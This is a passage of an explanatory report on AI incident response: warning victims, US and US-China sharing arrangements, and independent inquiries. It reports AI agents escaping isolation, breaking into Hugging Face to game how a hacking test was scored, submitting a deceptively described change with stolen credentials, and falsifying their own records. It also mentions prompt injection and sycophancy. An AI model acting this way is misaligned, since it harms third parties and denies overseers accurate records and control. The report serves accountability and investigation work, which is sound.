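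If a chatbot has been giving the wrong dose of a drug, the developer or deployer has to search its conversations for the bad answer, because a network scan can't find the people harmed. Volunteers can supply examples of the wording, and a pharmacist can judge which answers were dangerous. Suppose the chatbot gave 100 bad answers a day for 30 days, each to a different person. If three-quarters of those 3,000 people were signed in, so that the company can message them, and a third of those open the message, only 750 will see the warning. The company therefore also needs to warn the public, preferably through pharmacies and doctors. The message should ask users to pass the warning on to anyone they were asking for, and its subject line should leave out medical details in case other people use the account.

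### A warning that people act on

For most other repairs, a responder can write to the owner in the following way.

1. Find an address that somebody reads. In Stock and colleagues' first round, 85% of emails to addresses beginning with "security@" bounced. A contact listed on the organisation's website or in the network's registration record is usually better. Phone calls take more work, so save them for urgent cases.
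2. Prove who you are. Give your real name and group, and publish a notice on the group's website that the owner can find without clicking a link. Don't ask for a password or attach a program. A digital signature on the email made no clear difference in the 2017 trial.
3. Give her the same details and evidence as in a request to contain an incident, and put them in the message itself. Only about 17% of Li and colleagues' recipients followed a link to further details.
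4. Ask for one action first. For example: "Please revoke the key ending in 4F2A today. Someone used it from an unfamiliar address at 14:05 UTC on 11 July." Later steps can go underneath.
5. Name a person who will answer questions, with a phone number and the hours when she is available.
6. Follow up. Check whether the problem is still there, using only what is publicly visible, and send a reminder after two weeks. In the 2017 trial the first reminder was followed by more repairs but the second was not. After that, try the hosting company or the national response team. If the owner has taken the first step, ask about the next one, because many of the operators who patched Heartbleed never replaced their keys.

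## Dividing the work with governments

A volunteer whose warnings go unanswered may need help from someone who can force the owner to act. A court can order a registry to hand over a domain name, and police with a warrant can seize a server. Companies can ask for some of these orders in a civil suit, but they can't search a house or arrest anyone. A government's intelligence services may also already know the attacker, and its diplomats can raise the matter with another government.

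Non-state responders can usually find the engineer who can block a threat faster than governments can, and borders slow them down less. China's registry joined the defence against the Conficker worm soon after ICANN asked, while a formal request from American prosecutors to Chinese ones would probably have taken months.

### Estonia in 2007

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots followed, and from 27 April attackers flooded the websites of Estonian ministries, newspapers and banks with traffic. Some attackers were individuals following instructions on Russian-language forums, but the larger waves of traffic came from botnets.

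Hillar Aarelaid, who ran Estonia's small national response team, could get foreign traffic blocked as it entered the country. This kept sites working for people in Estonia but cut off everyone abroad. Stopping the traffic near its source was better, but that had to be done on foreign networks, whose operators had no reason to obey an Estonian official they had never heard of.

Europe's network operators happened to be holding a conference in Tallinn in the second week of May. Joshua Davis described what happened in Wired that August. Kurtis Lindqvist, Patrik Fältström and Bill Woodcock, in town for the conference, belonged to a trust group whose members could get a machine cut off the internet with an email. They met Aarelaid on 8 May and worked with his team that night, as a new wave of attacks arrived. The Estonians identified the sources, the visitors wrote to the operators of the networks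 involved, and by morning traffic was close to normal.

The operators reduced the damage, but the attacks continued for more than a week and took Estonia's largest bank offline for short periods. Estonian prosecutors asked Russia for help under a legal assistance treaty, and Russia refused. The only person convicted was a student in Estonia, who paid a fine.

### GameOver Zeus in 2014

GameOver Zeus was malware that stole banking passwords and delivered ransomware. The US Department of Justice estimated that it had infected between 500,000 and a million computers and caused losses of more than $100 million.

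The botnet had no central server to seize. Each infected machine kept a list of others and got its updates from them. Researchers could send out false entries until the machines knew only addresses that the defenders controlled. But a machine that lost contact with the others would try 1,000 algorithmically generated domain names a week, much as Conficker did, so the defenders had to take control of those domains at the same time. Researchers had tried to take over the botnet before, and the gang had regained control.

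Feeding false entries to hundreds of thousands of strangers' computers might count as unauthorised access. The Department of Justice therefore sued the alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, and his associates in a federal court in Pittsburgh. On 28 May 2014 the judge allowed the government to redirect the infected machines to a substitute server and record their addresses, but not the contents of their communications. The orders also required American registries to redirect the fallback domain names and American internet providers to block the Russian domains.

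Two days later, researchers Brett Stone-Gross of Dell SecureWorks and Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike began the technical work alongside the FBI, while police in several countries seized servers. Other companies and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation helped trace and warn victims.

In July the department told the court that the number of infected machines had fallen by 31%, and that nearly all those still infected now contacted only the substitute server. Criminals released a new version of the malware that month. Bogachev was still free in Russia, and a $3 million reward the US government offered in 2015 did not lead to his arrest.

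| | Estonia | GameOver Zeus |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Aarelaid's team chose what to request; each network decided for itself | Prosecutors proposed the plan and a judge approved it |
| Who acted | Network operators in many countries | Researchers, registries and internet providers, with police seizing servers |
| Who bore the legal risk | Each operator, if it cut off an innocent customer | Mainly the US government, for actions under the orders; foreign law remained uncertain |
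| Time needed | Hours | Months of preparation |

Estonia's method suits an AI agent that is plainly attacking someone, because a network can block the traffic at once and unblock it if the request was wrong. Responders need a court order or the owner's permission to change anything on other people's machines. For example, if agents have set up a message board on a stranger's server, a volunteer shouldn't break in to post false instructions meant to stop them, though a moderator can try this on her own wiki.

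### Why so little comes back

Responders often complain that they send information to the government and hear nothing more, as members of the Conficker group did. Officials usually give these reasons:

- The information comes from a classified source, and an attacker who learns what the government knows may work out how it knows.
- Publicity could warn a suspect before an arrest, and court rules may keep evidence secret.
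- The victim reported in confidence.
- Telling one company and not its competitors would be unfair.

These are good reasons to hide a warning's source, but they rarely justify giving no answer. An official can often say "block this address" without explaining why, or tell a volunteer that the team already has her information and she can stop collecting it.

The complaint is also less true of automated warnings. The Department of Homeland Security runs a free system that sends indicators directly to participants' security equipment. Most of those indicators come from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). But the department's inspector general found in 2024 that the number shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one major federal contributor had stopped. Michael Daniel leads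 the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data. He said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the government's cybersecurity agency was now sending fewer alerts, which he blamed on cuts in staff and money.

A group can ask for something in return before it hands over its data. It is more useful to have a named official who promises to confirm within a day whether a report helped than to have a seat at a monthly briefing.

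### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages American companies to share threat information with one another and with the government. It shares the initials CISA with the cybersecurity agency, which a different law created. Sharing is voluntary, and anyone who follows the Act's rules gets several protections:

- Nobody can sue them for sharing or receiving the information.
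- Competitors can exchange it without breaking antitrust law.
- Regulators can't use it to take enforcement action against the company that shared it.
- It is exempt from federal and state freedom-of-information laws.

The person sharing the information must first remove personal details that are unrelated to the threat.

As of early December 2026, the Act is in force only until 11 December. It first expired on 30 September 2025 and has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). In February 2026 Congress retroactively renewed it until the end of September (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). Another temporary extension followed. Business groups now want Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal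 of information sharing law*, 2026).

A longer renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, chair of the responsible committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment that would bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He is angry largely about the cybersecurity agency's earlier efforts to influence moderation of posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the Act with the agency. The dispute resembles the one over the CTI League's disinformation team, and it now threatens protections unrelated to disinformation.

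It is unclear how much harm the uncertainty has done. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) cites Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs as saying that some organisations stopped sharing altogether during the 2025 lapse, though he gave no names or numbers. Daniel had not seen much change, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share. Both could be right, since Daniel mostly hears from companies that were already committed to sharing.

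#### Volunteers and AI failures

As written, the Act covers unaffiliated volunteers, because it protects "private entities" and defines these to include any person. It protects the sharing of information, but not whatever a volunteer did to get it. She can monitor someone else's system only with the owner's written consent, and the Act gives her no right to break into an attacker's server. When she reports to the government, protection from lawsuits also depends on using an approved route, so she should check the route before sending anything sensitive.

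The Act is harder to apply to AI failures. The Congressional Research Service notes that it doesn't specifically address AI. It covers "cyber threat indicators", meaning information needed to describe or identify a threat to a computer system or its data, and "defensive measures" against such threats. The table applies those definitions to some likely reports, though no court has ruled on these cases.

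| What a responder wants to share | Is it covered? |
|---|---|
| The address from which an AI agent is breaking into hospitals | Probably, even if nobody told the agent to do it |
| A hidden instruction that makes an AI assistant leak its user's files | Probably |
| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon | Doubtful, because the safeguard protects people and not a computer system |
| Signs that someone is copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers, known as distillation | Unclear |
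| A chatbot's wrong drug doses | No |

Daniel told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what companies need for AI, but that Congress should add terms such as distillation. He suggested renewing the Act unchanged for a few years while legislators work on those terms. That seems sensible for attacks, but widening a cybersecurity law to include bad medical advice would be awkward. A separate protection for people who share evidence of harmful AI failures would be clearer.

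### Arrangements for AI incidents

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which companies and government bodies plan for and respond to cyber threats together. In 2024 the JCDC tested its approach to AI with an exercise simulating an attack on an AI system. A participant from Cisco, the network equipment company, listed some of the other participants, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Palantir, several AI security companies, the FBI and the National Security Agency. This partial list includes no hospitals, volunteer groups or independent evaluators.

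Under the resulting playbook, released in January 2025, partners are supposed to share information early. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), agency staff then check the information, remove identifying details, add what they know and pass it on under the Traffic Light Protocol. They may also warn victims. People outside the collaborative can send information by email, and CISA accepts incomplete reports.

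The fact sheet's checklist covers much the same details as any usable report of an AI failure. It also includes a question about which outside systems the model may have had direct access to. A volunteer group could copy that question whether or not it works with CISA.

However, the playbook excludes risks to human life, health, property and the environment, and leaves organisations to follow their own procedures for those. It also excludes fairness and ethics. The wrong drug dose is therefore out of scope, as are most of the harms in the OECD's definition of an AI incident. The playbook's legal protections depend on the 2015 Act, so they will be in doubt if the Act lapses again.

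The break-in at Hugging Face does not clearly fit the playbook's definition of an AI incident, which Raunak and Cihon quote. The definition requires a threat to an AI system, to other systems that the AI system enables or creates, or to information stored on any of these systems. The agents attacked a company that hosts models, so some of its systems might qualify. If they had broken into a bakery's accounts instead, the playbook would hardly have applied, though the bakery could still have reported an ordinary intrusion.

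#### NIST, CAISI and a planned sharing centre

NIST would cover more kinds of failure. The AI Action Plan directs NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to work with industry on standards and best practices for AI incident response. The plan also mentions "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that response teams take to a victim's site. Cihon works at CAISI and Raunak at NIST's information technology laboratory.

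They proposed two sets of guidance in May 2026, and the one on misuse and malfunction would help more with incidents that the JCDC playbook excludes. Their examples include chatbots that encourage delusions or self-harm, and a foreign state that uses many accounts to run hacking operations. But the guidance would concentrate on national security and public safety, so a wrongly refused loan may get little attention. Its working definition also requires actual harm, which excludes near misses.

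Some incidents would need both sets. When an agent escapes a test and breaks into another company, its developer is dealing with a malfunction and the victim with an intrusion. If they follow different handbooks, someone should make sure each handbook includes a step for contacting the other party. Outsiders have had some chance to raise this, since industry and civil society groups gave presentations at the May workshop, which also had a panel on who is responsible for AI agents.

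The planned AI-ISAC, the Action Plan's information-sharing centre for AI security, would warn critical infrastructure operators of security threats. Independent researchers may not qualify for membership, and because the centre would focus on security, it would have little use for reports of AI systems giving bad medical advice.

#### The US-China channel

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc reported that the proposal left out export controls on chips (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Leaving them out probably helped, since a dispute over chips could have held up an agreement about emergencies.

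The two governments announced the channel after a summit later that week. Their statements match closely, except that the American one calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence", the name President Trump prefers. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody knew which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would tell the other. Bessent has since said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reported that the public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. When the leaders met again on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication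 on AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

The channel could be valuable if an American model attacked a Chinese power company and Beijing had to decide within hours whether this was an act of war. A call from Washington naming the developer might prevent a dangerous mistake. But the call would be possible only if the developer had already told Washington, and OpenAI did not connect its agents with a break-in until 20 July, nine days after it began.

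For most incidents, contacting the developer directly would be quicker than going through the channel between the two governments. A volunteer who finds a dangerous flaw in a Chinese open-weight model should write to the company that made it, because she can't use the government channel herself and the flaw may not interest either government.

| Arrangement | Who can take part | Has it handled an AI incident? | What it leaves out |
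|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC playbook | Partner companies and agencies; others can email information | None publicly known; it grew out of exercises | Harm to life, health, property or the environment |
| NIST and CAISI guidance | Industry and civil society, through workshops | No; its purpose is to advise responders | Near misses, under the working definition for misuse and malfunction |
| AI-ISAC | Undecided as of February 2026; intended for critical infrastructure | None publicly known | Probably failures that aren't security threats |
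| US-China channel | The two governments | None publicly known | Other countries, companies and volunteers |

### When a state asks volunteers to attack

Governments sometimes want volunteers for more than defence. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, invited people everywhere to join an "IT Army". Its Telegram channel listed Russian targets and had about 300,000 subscribers at its peak. Most participants ran simple programs that flooded websites with traffic.

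They did cause some disruption. In May 2022, attacks on a Russian system for tracking alcohol sales delayed deliveries. The next month, President Putin's speech at an economic forum in St Petersburg started about an hour late, after what the Kremlin described as an attack on the forum's admission system. The IT Army had listed the forum as a target, though this doesn't prove that its members were responsible.

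Most amateurs soon lost interest. In *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, Vu and colleagues studied the channel's announcements and records of attacks on websites in both countries. They found that a surge in low-level attacks faded after a few weeks and played only a minor part in the conflict. But a smaller core of the IT Army carried on for years.

The volunteers took legal risks that Ukraine could not remove. Someone in Manchester who floods a Russian bank's website with traffic may be breaking British law, even if a Ukrainian minister asked her to do it. Criminals also stole volunteers' passwords by offering them malware disguised as attack programs. Many of the volunteers' targets were civilian, including banks and other businesses.

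In October 2023 Tilman Rodenhäuser and Mauro Vignati, advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, published eight rules for civilian hackers in wartime, based on existing international humanitarian law:

1. Do not attack civilian objects.
2. Do not use malware or other tools that spread by themselves and damage military and civilian systems alike.
3. When attacking a military target, do everything feasible to limit the effect on civilians.
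4. Leave medical and humanitarian facilities alone.
5. Do not attack anything the population needs to survive, such as drinking water, or anything that could release dangerous forces, such as a dam or nuclear plant.
6. Do not threaten violence to spread terror among civilians.
7. Do not encourage others to break the law of war.
8. Follow these rules even if the enemy does not.

The advisers also reminded governments that a state is responsible for what hackers do under its instructions or control, must not encourage them to break the law of war, and must try to prevent and punish violations. Hackers may lose their legal protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. The IT Army and Killnet, a pro-Russian group, told the BBC that they would follow the rules. Lawyers disagree about whether temporarily blocking a website counts as an "attack" under the law of war, so a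 group could block websites and still claim to comply.

The second rule is especially hard to follow with an AI agent. A volunteer may tell it to attack one military server, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests showed that agents can end up in systems that nobody chose as targets.

An AI response group should refuse such requests, and write this into its rules before a war or crisis makes refusal look disloyal. Lindqvist, Fältström and Woodcock could help Estonia because operators abroad trusted their emails. If a group's members have attacked Russian or Chinese companies, an engineer in Moscow or Shenzhen could get into serious trouble for helping the group, even if the group asks her only to disconnect an agent that is attacking a hospital.

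## Investigating the cause afterwards

An inquiry tries to explain why an incident happened, so that people can fix more than the last thing that went wrong. OpenAI could close the hole through which its agents had reached the internet without knowing why the agents were looking for one. That would prevent the same escape, but other agents might look just as hard and find a different hole.

Investigators need five things:

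- records that somebody saved before the repairs began;
- access to the systems and people involved;
- enough time to study them;
- the right to publish what they find;
- no stake in the result.

A company's own staff usually have the first three. Outsiders have a better claim to the other two, but the company decides how much they see unless they can compel it to cooperate.

### Two models from cybersecurity

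One model is the Conficker study, in which a government paid outsiders to review a response and got frank criticism of itself. But the study came out nearly two years after the busiest weeks of the response, so its lessons could only help with later outbreaks.

President Biden ordered the creation of the US Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, after Russian hackers had broken into federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. Its members were senior officials and private-sector experts who served alongside their regular jobs. The board couldn't subpoena anyone, so it relied on companies to cooperate, though refusing would have made them look bad.

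Between 2022 and 2024 the board published three reports, on a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, a gang of young hackers called Lapsus$, and a 2023 break-in at Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. Heather Adkins of Google, the board's deputy chair, recused herself from the review of Microsoft, a Google competitor.

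Microsoft said in September 2023 that the hackers probably found the key in a file saved after a software crash. It later told the board that it had no evidence of this, but it corrected its public statement only in March 2024, after the board asked about it repeatedly. The board couldn't establish how the hackers got the key, and Microsoft no longer had logs that might have shown it. But the board concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

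The board was less independent of the government than of the companies. Biden ordered it to start with the SolarWinds attack, but it never reviewed that attack. A review would have meant examining the government's own failures too. In January 2025, while the board was investigating Chinese break-ins at American phone companies, the new Trump administration dismissed all its members, along with those of the Department of Homeland Security's other advisory committees.

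### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside inquiry into an AI incident so far took place because OpenAI agreed to it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits. They took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR is funded by donations.

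OpenAI had planned a two-day visit at the end of July, but the investigators found gaps in the material, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit OpenAI added a much larger set, covering nearly every agent that had used the main message board. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

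To check whether anything was missing from their transcripts, they took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, though many transcripts lacked small parts. Volunteers can run a similar check when a company hands over its logs, by taking random events from the victim's records and looking for each one in the company's logs.

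The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined anyway, partly because they expected it to help the other agents.

Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a hacking test, ExploitGym, was scored. OpenAI had first said that the agents were after the test's answers, but many of them already had a way to produce those. ExploitGym requires an agent to break into a program through one particular weakness, and an estimated 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks found the answers by other means, but assumed that an automated scorer would notice and fail them. As far as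 the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't using that check, so the agents could simply have handed in their answers.

Given the agents' real motive, removing impossible tasks and giving agents an accepted way to report that a task can't be done may help prevent similar incidents. If the agents had only wanted the answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on guarding the answers better. Anthropic's incident of January 2026 also supports these measures, since Claude had accidentally made its exercise impossible and a software fault stopped it from giving up. Two cases don't prove that impossible tasks cause break-ins, especially since both were hacking tests, but developers can easily check their own tests for impossible tasks.

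Some of the agents had also falsified parts of their own records. The investigators found only small cases that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

### Using AI to investigate AI

Three people could not have read all this in six days. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. Even if the average were one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, reading 1,300 of them at 250 words a minute would take one person 65,000 hours, more than thirty years of full-time work.

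The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, the model's cybersecurity safeguards hindered the work, much as other companies' safeguards had hindered Hugging Face. After OpenAI switched off its safeguards, the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Much of the agents' work was poor. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the messages were hard to understand out of context, and they expect other errors remain.

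Using GPT-5.6 Sol to review the attack caused a further problem, because about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. As a reviewer, it tended to interpret events from the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The reviewing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

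Cotra told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the investigators don't think the model deceived them but have no way to confirm it. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation".

Using AI was still the right decision, since the alternative was to read a tiny sample. The main findings are also supported by evidence that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, such as the messages themselves and the agents' quoted reasoning. The model's accounts of what individual agents meant deserve more caution. Another developer's model could have checked the analysis, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send its transcripts to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem, and Hugging Face had already shown that such a model could do this kind of work.

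### How independent was the inquiry?

OpenAI allowed the investigators to examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked to add. The questions covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or why OpenAI's safeguards had failed.

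OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100, so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the rest. They could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and wrote that it had not, except where noted in the report.

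Critics said the team was too small and the range of dates it could examine was too narrow, and they thought it absurd to have a model investigate an attack in which it had taken part. Some argued that the inquiry should not be called independent, because METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill. One critic thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they realised that the agents' planning might have begun outside the permitted dates.

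The critics are right about the scope, because an inquiry that leaves out training and safeguards can explain what the agents were trying to do but not why OpenAI had such agents or why nobody stopped them. OpenAI examined its safeguards itself. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the length of OpenAI's report as 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside report. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's report for quoting almost none of its models' or employees' reasoning.

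But the inquiry was independent in some sense. The investigators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, and they listed the weaknesses of their own work in more detail than most of their critics did. If they had withdrawn, the public would probably know much less, because, as Platformer pointed out, OpenAI did not have to disclose this much.

The investigators had raised a harder problem in a footnote to the report. They want companies to keep inviting outside investigators and knew that a harsh report might discourage this. They stand by their conclusions but frankly acknowledged that this concern had affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. A company may therefore influence a voluntary inquiry without removing a word, and readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

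#### More access, more secrets

METR's later work at Anthropic shows another difficulty, although it involved risk assessments, not incident inquiries. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report.

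In October, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also states that independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. The next month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which kinds of evidence were missing.

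Deeper access is worth having even on these terms, because it gives evaluators better evidence for their conclusions. But readers have to take more of those conclusions on trust, so it matters more that the evaluators have nothing to gain.

A volunteer group that receives an invitation like OpenAI's has the most bargaining power before it accepts, especially if the company has already announced an outside inquiry. It should ask for:

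- permission to follow the evidence beyond the agreed dates;
- a written promise that the company will preserve its records and keep the model in working order;
- a deadline for the company's review, which may remove trade secrets and private data but not conclusions;
- the right to describe what the company removed and whether it mattered;
- a free choice of analysis tools, including an AI model from another developer;
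- the right to announce that it has withdrawn, and why.

### What evidence to collect

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from how aviation investigators study human error and looks for three kinds of cause. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task, excessive permissions or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are mistakes the agent makes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting.

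One incident usually has several causes. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, and the developer's failure to filter such instructions is a system factor. The distinction is useful because different people can fix each factor. The user's employer can block the page immediately while the developer works on the filter.

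System factors are the hardest for outsiders to see. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. OpenAI wasn't sure why, but suspected that several changes that had each looked helpful had combined badly. If the developer is unsure even with all its training records, a volunteer who has only the flattering answers has little chance of finding the cause.

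The table applies the three kinds of cause to the Hugging Face intrusion. The entry on training is only a possibility. An OpenAI researcher suggested it, and the investigators were not allowed to pursue it.

| Kind of cause | Example | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training to work with other agents may have made the agents too willing to join in | Training data and records, and the model itself |
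| Contextual factor | Many tasks were impossible, and agents who should have been isolated shared a software server | The test's files, network settings and a list of each agent's permissions |
| Cognitive error | Agents wrongly assumed that a scorer would check how they had found the answers | Complete transcripts with the agents' written reasoning |

In late July, shortly before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR described the access it thought investigators needed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the requests, which are useful for judging the access the investigators then received.

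| What METR wanted | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or the original test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| A search of the training data for similar behaviour | No |
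| For the deepest inquiries, tests that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | No |

The most serious gap was the investigators' lack of access to the model. With access, they could have changed one thing at a time, for example by giving the agents only tasks that could be completed and seeing whether they still attacked anyone. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Containing the model this way was sensible, but an inquiry needs a way to run such a model on an isolated machine under supervision.

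According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The six days at OpenAI make more sense as a narrower first inquiry, provided that somebody follows it with a full one.

Responders can preserve much of the evidence before anyone has agreed to an inquiry. In the first hours they should ask the developer, deployer and victim to stop any automatic deletion and to save:

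- the agent's commands, the results and its written reasoning, with the exact time of each action;
- the model's version and settings, its standing instructions and the connecting software as they were at the time;
- the accounts, tools and network connections the agent could use, including any it wasn't supposed to have;
- every alert, and who decided what to do about it;
- the victim's own logs, for comparison.

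Exact times are easy to overlook. The transcripts from OpenAI gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. They tested their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI found the actual times.

Somebody should also copy the records to a system that the agent can't reach. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the software server that held their message board before OpenAI had copied the board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered it, but couldn't be certain.

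Gathering the records can itself uncover something, as it did with Anthropic's fourth incident.

### Who could order an inquiry

A coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion, as MacKenzie reported in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. Others, including Arnold and Llerena, want a permanent body. Quoted in Common Dreams, the two noted that everyone known to have examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They would give a federal agency the power to demand documents and testimony, and have it work with outside experts such as METR.

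Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. It has the subpoena power that the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked, and its own full-time investigators. American law also bars people from using its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for an airline's engineers to be frank. An AI board would need a similar rule, or companies would send lawyers to every interview. Subpoena power would also largely solve the problem in the METR footnote, since investigators wouldn't depend on companies inviting them back.

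Crash investigators can usually examine wreckage without revealing how to build a better aircraft, but the evidence about an AI model may include its developer's most valuable secrets. A board investigating AI incidents would therefore need secure facilities and strict rules against leaks. It would also compete for staff with the companies it investigates, which pay far more.

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (October 2026) proposes an international body that would record containment failures, meaning cases in which a model gets out of the environment meant to hold it. The 420 scientists who signed it include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Dan Boneh. Companies would have to report security incidents that involve containment failures, and the reports would eventually become public. The letter also asks developers to keep models with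 hacking abilities off the internet at first, and proposes that the new body set standards for safer ways of connecting them.

If OpenAI had reported the first signs of trouble in late May 2026 to a body that kept a shared record, and that body had warned other developers, Anthropic might have checked its test environments some weeks earlier. The warning would have come too late to prevent Anthropic's incidents of January and April.

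The letter's proposal is weaker on finding causes. Under it, the body would record and track failures, but the proposal doesn't give the body investigators, access to models or a way to punish a company that keeps quiet. The proposal also covers only containment failures, so a chatbot giving patients the wrong dose would not count. Companies could also argue about whether a model had escaped, since Anthropic's models got onto the internet through a connection somebody had left open.

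In aviation, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, the countries of the airline and manufacturer may take part, and a United Nations agency collects the reports. For AI, national boards with legal powers could similarly investigate while the international body kept the record. This arrangement would be slow to set up, judging by the US-China alert channel, whose details remain unsettled.

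No government is publicly known to have taken up the scientists' proposal by early December 2026, though two months is a short time for an international body. Developers could begin without such a body by sending their reports to one another and to an evaluator such as METR, which has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions at the major AI companies.

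## Keeping a volunteer response ready between incidents

Emergency coalitions tend to recruit most of their members in a few weeks and lose many of them within months. In April 2020, Krebs on Security asked whether the pandemic groups, which were still growing, would outlast the emergency. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance said he had been thinking a lot about how to keep the new working relationships going once the urgency faded.

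The Cyber Threat Coalition lost momentum first, and most of its members had stopped taking part by the summer of 2020. In Sophos AI's *Lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (October 2020), the coalition's founder, Joshua Saxe, set out a plan to turn it into a permanent "crisis commons". It would become a non-profit under the Cyber Threat Alliance and keep using software donated by companies such as Slack and Google. There is little public sign that the permanent body ever began work.

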